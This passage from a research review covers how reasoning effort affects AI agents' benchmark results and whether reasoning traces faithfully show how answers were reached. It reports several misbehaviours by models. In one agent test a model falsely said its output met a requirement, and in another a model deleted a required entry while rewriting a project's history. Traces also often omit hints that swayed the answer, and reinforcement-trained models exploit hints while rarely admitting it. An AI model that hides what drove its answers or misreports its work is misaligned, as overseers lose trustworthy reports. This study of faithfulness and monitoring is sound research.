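| GPT-5.6 Sol | 301 → 1,354 | 20.8 → 24.5 | 0.2 → 1.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 406 → 2,847 | 13.8 → 20.8 | 0.3 → 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,002 → 2,359 | 8.3 → 12.0 | 4.7 → 25.3 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,079 → 4,237 | 20.5 → 20.3 | 3.0 → 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 3,945 → 8,826 | 13.5 → 3.0 | 38.7 → 89.2 |

Sonnet 5 improved by seven points when it reasoned more. At high effort, it reasoned five times as much as Opus 5 but passed fewer tasks, so comparing only the two models would wrongly suggest that Sonnet 5 should reason less.

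Lai and colleagues write that raising effort from low to high significantly improved five of the ten models, left four unchanged and harmed one. Their task-by-task tests support only four of the improvements, those of Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Sol and Terra. Terra's gain barely reaches the usual significance threshold and would miss one corrected for the number of tests. The harm to Gemini 3.5 Flash is clear, since it lost 63 tasks and gained none.

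The effect of more thinking can vary by task, even for the same model. *CaveBench* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed models pictures taken inside a physical apparatus, such as a vehicle cabin with balloons and pendulums. The models had to work out which hidden controls had produced the changes at each of six steps, and an answer counted only if all six were right. When effort was raised from low to high, GPT-6.1 Sol's score on the 200 questions rose from 59.5 to 74.0 percent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash's fell from 15.5 to 8.0 percent. On *Argo-Bench*, the same change in effort raised the Gemini model's score by about eight points.

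The results also varied between types of apparatus. At high effort, GPT-6.1 Sol solved all ten questions about driven pendulums, up from four. On ten questions about stress patterns in a transparent material, it solved five, down from seven. The two-question drop could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the six-question gain on pendulums.

Sun and colleagues report that higher effort lowered accuracy in most runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which tests agents on many kinds of work. On *Argo-Bench*, by contrast, the GPT-6 and Claude models improved steadily as effort increased. This may be because the newer models make better use of the extra reasoning, but the tasks and the agent software differ too.

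### How extra reasoning does harm

Distraction is a common explanation for why more thinking can make answers worse, though there is little direct evidence for it. Lin and colleagues suggest that at higher effort a model may attend to more details in an image, misread some of them and build on the mistake. *Argo-Bench* similarly suggests that on long jobs a model may lose track of the original goal among the results of many tool calls.

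A clearer case comes from an *Argo-Bench* task about couriers who steal orders. The longer version of the prompt suggested using the company's past decisions to learn what thieves look like, but the company had missed more than half of the thieves it had investigated. GPT-6 Astra, at high effort, trained several statistical models on those decisions and caught none of the 78 thieves. With a shorter prompt that left out this advice, it caught 40 at the same effort level. The model worked carefully in the first case, but the advice still misled it. Because the experiment varied the prompt and not the effort, it doesn't show that less reasoning would have helped.

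**Abandoned correct answers** are easiest to see in small looped models such as TRM, which overwrote Sudoku solutions it had already found. Language models can do something similar. In another *Argo-Bench* task, about orders refused because a kitchen was full, Opus at high effort found the right code in the records, wrote that it was "deliberately NOT using" it, and got the wrong total by using a different field. Lin and colleagues found cases in which a model named the right control in its explanation but left it out of its final answer. Neither source reports how often this happens at each effort level, so it is unclear whether more reasoning makes it more common.

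Some of the largest losses from more thinking occur because models run out of steps. At high effort, Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its 20 steps on 89 percent of the CLASHarness tasks. Raising the limit to 40 steps increased its pass rate from 3.0 to 13.0 percent, about the same as at low effort with 20 steps. It still ran out on 44 percent of tasks, often after rereading the same files. Gemini 3.8 Flash improved more, from 12.8 percent with 20 steps to 29.2 percent with 40, so its low score in the shorter test was mostly due to the limit.

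Other tests have limits that longer reasoning can exceed. SWE-Bench Pro counts a correct repair as a failure if the run costs more than $5. In *Argo-Bench*, 65 runs filled the model's context, all of them by Qwen 3.8 Max, one of the models that stopped improving after medium effort. Users with the same limits would have the same failures, but the extra effort might be worthwhile for those who could raise the limits.

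A change in strategy can make a model fail a task it would otherwise pass, even when it has plenty of tokens left. Sun and colleagues used a language model to label the steps that agents took, and found that agents checked their own work more at higher effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks that Sonnet 5 passed at both the lowest and highest effort settings, checks rose from 6.6 to 12.3 per task. On tasks it failed at both settings, they rose from 4.3 to 5.5.

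More checking doesn't help if the model checks the wrong thing. In one Terminal-Bench task about inserting DNA, Sol at its highest effort reported that its result met a numerical requirement, but the result failed the test's check of that requirement. Its low-effort attempt passed. In another task, GLM-5.2 had to clean up a software project. At maximum effort, it also rewrote the project's history and deleted an entry that the task required it to keep. The run at lower effort did less and passed.

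## What does a reasoning trace show about how the answer was reached?

A model may work out its answer in the reasoning trace it writes beforehand, or it may settle on an answer early and then write text that only looks like reasoning. Readers can't always tell which happened. Even a trace that did produce the answer can leave out something that influenced it, such as a suggestion in the prompt. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace reports what produced the answer.

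### Four tests on one trace

Imagine that a model gets a version of the bat-and-ball question with a total of $2.30 and a difference of $2.00. It writes four sentences and answers 15 cents:

1. The ball costs *b*, so the bat costs *b* + 2.00.
2. Together they cost 2*b* + 2.00 = 2.30.
3. So 2*b* = 0.30 and *b* = 0.15.
4. Check: 0.15 + 2.15 = 2.30.

Researchers have four main ways to test whether the model needed this text. One uses a probe, a small program trained on many other questions to predict the model's final answer from its hidden states. Probes usually choose from a fixed set of options, so suppose the question offers 15, 25 and 30 cents.

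| Test | If the trace produced the answer | If the model had already settled on it |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the trace after sentence 1 and ask for the answer | 30 cents, or a guess | 15 cents |
| Change sentence 3 to 2*b* = 0.50 and *b* = 0.25, and remove the check | 25 cents | 15 cents |
| Replace the whole trace with dots | 30 cents, or a guess | 15 cents |
| Apply a probe to the hidden states after sentence 1 | No better than chance | 15 cents |

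None of these results is conclusive. If the model answers correctly after the cut, it could do without the rest of the trace, but it may still have used the rest when it was there. If it answers 15 cents despite the inserted error, it may have ignored the text, or it may have read it and corrected the mistake. With dots, it may do the algebra internally during the extra passes. A probe shows only that the hidden states contain information about the answer. To test whether the model uses that information, researchers can "steer" it by pushing the hidden states towards a different answer and checking whether the model's answer changes.

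### The tests of 2023

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) cut reasoning traces short, inserted mistakes into them or replaced them with dots. They tested a 175-billion-parameter chat model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and the traces averaged four sentences.

The trace's effect varied greatly between tasks. On algebra word problems, it changed the model's answer more than 60 percent of the time and raised accuracy from 28 to 43 percent. On three sets of school science questions, it changed fewer than 10 percent of the answers, and the model got 96 percent of the easiest set right with or without it. On a set of logic questions, the trace changed the answer fairly often but raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 percent, so a model can depend on its trace without becoming much more accurate.

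A smaller model, with 13 billion parameters, changed its answer after reasoning more often than the large model on seven of the eight sets. On addition problems, the trace also mattered less for larger models and easier sums. Filler dots did not raise accuracy, although some newer models do benefit from filler.

### Hints that models don't mention

Another approach is to plant a hint and see whether the model mentions it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes an early version of this test, which Turpin and colleagues ran in 2023. They biased their prompts, for instance by attributing an answer to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted towards the bias, but their explanations didn't mention it.

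Anthropic researchers later tested reasoning models this way in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, they used six kinds of hint. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. In a separate experiment, reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more often, but they mentioned doing so less than 2 percent of the time.

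Young extended the test to 12 open models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. Young counted a hint as having influenced the model if the model switched to that option, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 classified the trace as openly relying on the hint in 69.7 percent of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and was only weakly related to model size.

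Young also used a second method, which first searched the trace for telltale words such as "professor" and sent only unclear cases to a panel of three other models. These are the acknowledgment rates from the two methods, in percent:

| What the hint claimed | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9 | 97.3 |
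| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4 | 88.4 |

The judges disagreed most about the professor hint, probably because a trace can mention the professor without making clear that the answer depends on the professor's opinion. DeepSeek-R1's overall rate was 74.8 percent, almost twice what Anthropic had found. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, a possibly updated model and looser judging. The experiment may also have counted some cases in which a model switched to the hinted option for another reason, so there was no influence from the hint to report. These percentages are therefore poor estimates of how honest a model is in general, but in both studies many traces left out a hint that appeared to have changed the answer.

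### Easy questions and hard ones

The best evidence on when a model settles on its answer comes from Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*. They studied DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which mostly requires recall, and GPQA, which has harder science questions. At many points in each trace, they predicted the final answer in three ways: they used a probe to read the model's hidden states, made the model answer immediately, and had a second language model read the text so far and report which answer, if any, the first model had reached.

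On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the start of the trace, long before the reader could tell which answer was coming. On GPQA, all three started near chance and improved together. To measure the mismatch, the researchers compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose over the trace:

| Model | Difference on MMLU | Difference on GPQA |
|---|---|---|
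| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A value near zero means the text revealed the answer about as fast as the hidden states did. DeepSeek-R1's value was near zero on hard questions, but gpt-oss-120b still showed a considerable mismatch.

Boppana and colleagues call a model's text "performative" when the model already has an answer but doesn't disclose it. On a question about what people meant by "New World Order", the probe predicted option B with more than 90 percent confidence before DeepSeek-R1 had written anything. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, then went through all four options three times. On a question about Python, the probe at first predicted an answer that would be right in an old version of Python. At step 38, the model wrote about the newer version in the question, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed.

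Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. On MMLU, the probe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 started near chance and became accurate only in the second half of the trace.

When the researchers stopped DeepSeek-R1 as soon as the probe's confidence reached 95 percent, the model kept 97 percent of its accuracy on MMLU and used 68 percent fewer tokens.

### Answers settled before the trace

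Some models have largely settled on an answer before they write the first word of reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five small chat models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four kinds of yes-or-no question. They applied a probe just before the trace began and scored it by AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect probe would score 1.

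When Gemma 2 9B judged whether a statement contained an anachronism, the probe scored 0.999 at predicting its answer in advance, and writing a trace barely changed the model's accuracy (87.4 percent without a trace and 87.8 percent with one). On logic questions, the probe scored 0.878, and writing a trace raised accuracy from 65.4 to 89.6 percent. So the model's answer was harder to predict on the task where reasoning helped most.

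Cox and colleagues then steered the models towards the opposite answer. This changed more answers than steering equally hard in random directions, which suggests that the probes had found something the models use. The traces sometimes changed to match the new answer. For example, one model supported a steered answer to a sports question by writing that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player. But steering had little effect on a reasoning model that the researchers also tried.

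*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on reasoning models that decide whether to use a tool. The researchers could sometimes predict the decision before the model produced its first reasoning token. Steering the model, by altering its internal activations, reversed between 7 and 79 percent of decisions, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning trace often justified the new decision.

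A probe can also mislead by detecting the next word instead of a decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, studied puzzles in which a model names several candidates before choosing one. They trained one probe to predict the candidate the model was about to name and another to predict its final answer, and applied both just before the model named a wrong candidate. For Qwen3.5-4B, the first probe was right 96.6 percent of the time, but the second only 22.1 percent, close to chance. Predictions of the final answer were still at chance sixteen tokens before the model wrote it in the conclusion, but were right 85.7 percent of the time one token before.

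However, when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on MMLU, with a probe that could use the whole trace so far, the final answer was much easier to read than the next name. That setup is closer to the one in *Reasoning Theater*, where forced answers also agreed with the probe, so the evidence for early answers on easy questions still looks sound.

### The point where the answer settles

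Even when a trace does improve the answer, much of it may come after the important work. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked only at such traces and left out questions that the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. They cut each trace after every sentence, forced an answer and measured the model's confidence in it. The gain from sentence *i* is

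Δᵢ = *p*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ₋₁,

where *p*ᵢ is the confidence after that sentence. In the imagined bat-and-ball trace, suppose confidence starts at 0.30 and then goes to 0.32, 0.45, 0.95 and 0.96. The gains are 0.02, 0.13, 0.50 and 0.01. The largest comes from sentence 3, which states the price, so that is where the model commits to its answer. The check in sentence 4 adds almost nothing.

Real traces often have a similar jump. For gpt-oss-20b on competition mathematics, the largest gain was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The jump came after 43 to 68 percent of the tokens for gpt-oss-20b, depending on the test, but after only 13 to 23 percent for a Gemma 4 model.

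The researchers also changed some of the numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME problems. When they altered 20 percent of the numbers up to the jump, the model gave its original answer in 61 percent of runs. When they altered the same share after the jump, it did so in 95 percent. When they altered half the numbers, the figures were 27 and 72 percent.

The comparison slightly exaggerates the difference because, when the errors came early, the researchers removed the rest of the trace, leaving the model no later text to help it recover. Altering half the numbers in the text after the jump still changed 28 percent of the answers, so Scalena and colleagues' conclusion that this text has "little to no impact" is too strong. A check that finds no mistake also leaves the answer unchanged, so researchers can only test whether a check works when there is a mistake to find.

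### Does direct mode really switch reasoning off?

The choice of mode can change when a model makes its decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that has to decide whether to intervene. In direct mode, a probe could predict the decision almost perfectly before the model wrote anything (an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a prediction from the input text alone). In thinking mode, the probe did little better than the text-based prediction at that point, but its AUC was 0.976 by the end of the trace.

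But a model in direct mode can still write out its reasoning as part of the answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, compared Qwen3-8B with an older Qwen model that has no thinking mode. They also counted words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively" across all the answers:

| Test | Model and mode | Correct (%) | Average tokens | "Wait" and similar words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
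| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, thinking | 92.8 | 4,384 | 83,703 |
| MATH500 | Qwen3-8B, direct | 82.9 | 958 | 646 |
| MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 59.9 | 703 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, thinking | 63.3 | 11,395 | 12,184 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-8B, direct | 24.0 | 4,062 | 184 |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 6.7 | 1,729 | 0 |

The switch clearly works to some extent, since direct answers are much shorter. But when another language model checked the direct answers of three Qwen3 models, it found reasoning in 92 to 100 percent of them. The prompts may have caused some of this reasoning, since the only one the paper prints in full includes an instruction to reason step by step.

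The two models in the table also come from different generations, so Wang and colleagues trained new ones from a single base model. They trained one only to answer directly and another, the hybrid, to answer either directly or with a reasoning trace. On MATH500, the direct-only model averaged 430 tokens per answer and 53.1 percent accuracy. The hybrid in direct mode averaged 2,971 tokens and 77.4 percent, so learning to write traces had also changed its direct answers. On AIME, the hybrid's direct answers averaged only 854 tokens, and it solved 5 percent of the problems.

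The two modes separated more cleanly when the model had more training data, when it saw more examples of direct answers, and when it learned to reason before learning both modes. Using different questions for each mode also helped, although models that have to choose a mode themselves may learn better from seeing the same question answered in both modes. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) argues that better training may not be enough, because both modes share the same parameters. Its method gives each mode a separate path through part of the network, which made direct answers shorter and more accurate.

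Newer models also reason in their answers. In *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested six models and had GPT-5.5 judge whether the text before each answer contained at least one step of inference. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote such a step for 99.9 percent of open-ended questions. Such steps were less common on multiple-choice questions and least common on yes-or-no questions.

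A model can still write out its working when thinking is turned off, so Lei and colleagues also tried strict instructions to give only the answer. On open-ended questions, the five models whose thinking could be fully disabled gave only the answer about 40 percent of the time, up from almost never. Their average accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points. The working in the "direct" answers had apparently been improving accuracy in much the same way as a reasoning trace.

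### Length, "wait" and backtracking

Length is a poor sign of a faithful trace. In Young's tests, gpt-oss-120b wrote some of the shortest traces, with a median of 951 tokens, and acknowledged 84.9 percent of the hints that influenced it. OLMo-3-7B-Think wrote the longest, with a median of 3,818 tokens, and acknowledged 56.9 percent.

Counting words such as "wait" can underestimate or overestimate how much a model reasons. On MATH500, Qwen3-8B used these words less than one percent as often in direct mode as in thinking mode, although nearly all its direct answers contained working. Scalena and colleagues found that hedging language remained common after gpt-oss-20b had settled on its answer.

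**Backtracking** is slightly more informative. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence never fell below 90 percent. Boppana and colleagues found that 2.0 percent of the steps in these traces were moments of reconsidering, sudden insight or backtracking, compared with 4.5 percent in the other traces. They take this as a sign that such moments reflect real uncertainty. That may often be so, but the moments also occurred in the high-confidence traces, and they did not reliably come just before or after a change in the probe's prediction.

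Rechecking an answer rarely changes it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on mathematics problems and located every point where a model reached a possible answer. In more than 90 percent of cases, the next answer was the same or equally correct. Corrections of a wrong answer usually made up less than 2 percent of cases. The text after a model's first answer used 16.8 to 47.8 percent of its tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models rechecked more on easy problems than on hard ones.

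Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, gave checks a mistake to catch. They altered the numbers in a step and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with errors in those steps as well. A step's score is the average of the two changes:

score = ½(|change with earlier steps intact| + |change with earlier steps altered|).

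Suppose that altering the check in the bat-and-ball trace lowers the model's confidence in the answer, 15 cents, from 0.96 to 0.95 when the earlier steps are intact. When those steps contain errors, confidence is 0.40 with the correct check and 0.10 with the altered one. The score is the average of the two differences, ½(0.01 + 0.30) = 0.155. Most of it comes from the second case, where a correct check can help the model recover the answer. If the check made no difference there, the score would be 0.005.

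The researchers call steps that score 0.005 or less "decorative". On competition mathematics, these made up nearly 60 percent of the steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35 percent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 percent for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Some were checks that the model didn't use even when they were needed.

This method probably overstates how many steps are decorative, because it forces an answer immediately after each step. A step that sets up an equation may have little effect on an immediate answer but make the next five steps possible. Zhao and colleagues found that removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps preserved most of the accuracy. But the model had already written the later steps, so this doesn't show that it could have found them without the earlier ones.

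### When users see only a summary

Some companies don't show users the raw reasoning trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, Claude's raw trace is never available through the company's developer interface. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, or no text at all, which is the default for the newest models. Anthropic says this helps prevent misuse. Developers pay for all the reasoning tokens either way. Several models may also refuse to repeat their reasoning in the answer. By contrast, *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) lists DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral as showing raw traces both in their apps and to developers as of March 2026.

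An outsider who sees only a summary can't cut the trace at a chosen sentence or insert an error, so they can't run these tests. A summary may also obscure the order of events. If a model first wrote "30 cents" and then corrected itself, the summary might mention only the algebra. Hesitation or confidence in a summary may come from the model that wrote the summary. A summary may also leave out an admission in the original trace.

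People who see only the answer can miss even more. In a rough word search, Young found that 87.5 percent of traces and 28.6 percent of final answers mentioned the hint. For gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93 percent of traces and 0 percent of final answers. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) cites this gap as a reason for people who monitor AI systems to read the trace as well as the answer.

### What an incomplete trace is good for

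A trace can omit what influenced the model and still contain calculations that the model needs, so reading traces, and having models write them, can still be useful. Suppose a professor's hint leads a model to consider option C, and the model then writes four lines of algebra that support C without mentioning the hint. Changing a number in the algebra might still change the answer. Answers often changed or got worse when researchers altered the numbers before gpt-oss-20b had settled on an answer, or when strict instructions stopped models from writing out their working.

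*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful even if it doesn't mention the hint. It also warns that searching for certain words can mislead, because a model may mention a hint that had no effect on its reasoning. The hint experiments therefore measure one kind of omission, and a low score doesn't mean that the rest of the trace is false.

How far to trust a trace depends on what the reader uses it for. If a model recommends a job applicant and its trace doesn't mention the applicant's name or age, the omission is weak evidence that these had no influence. If the trace contains a mathematical proof, a reader can check each line, and the proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it.
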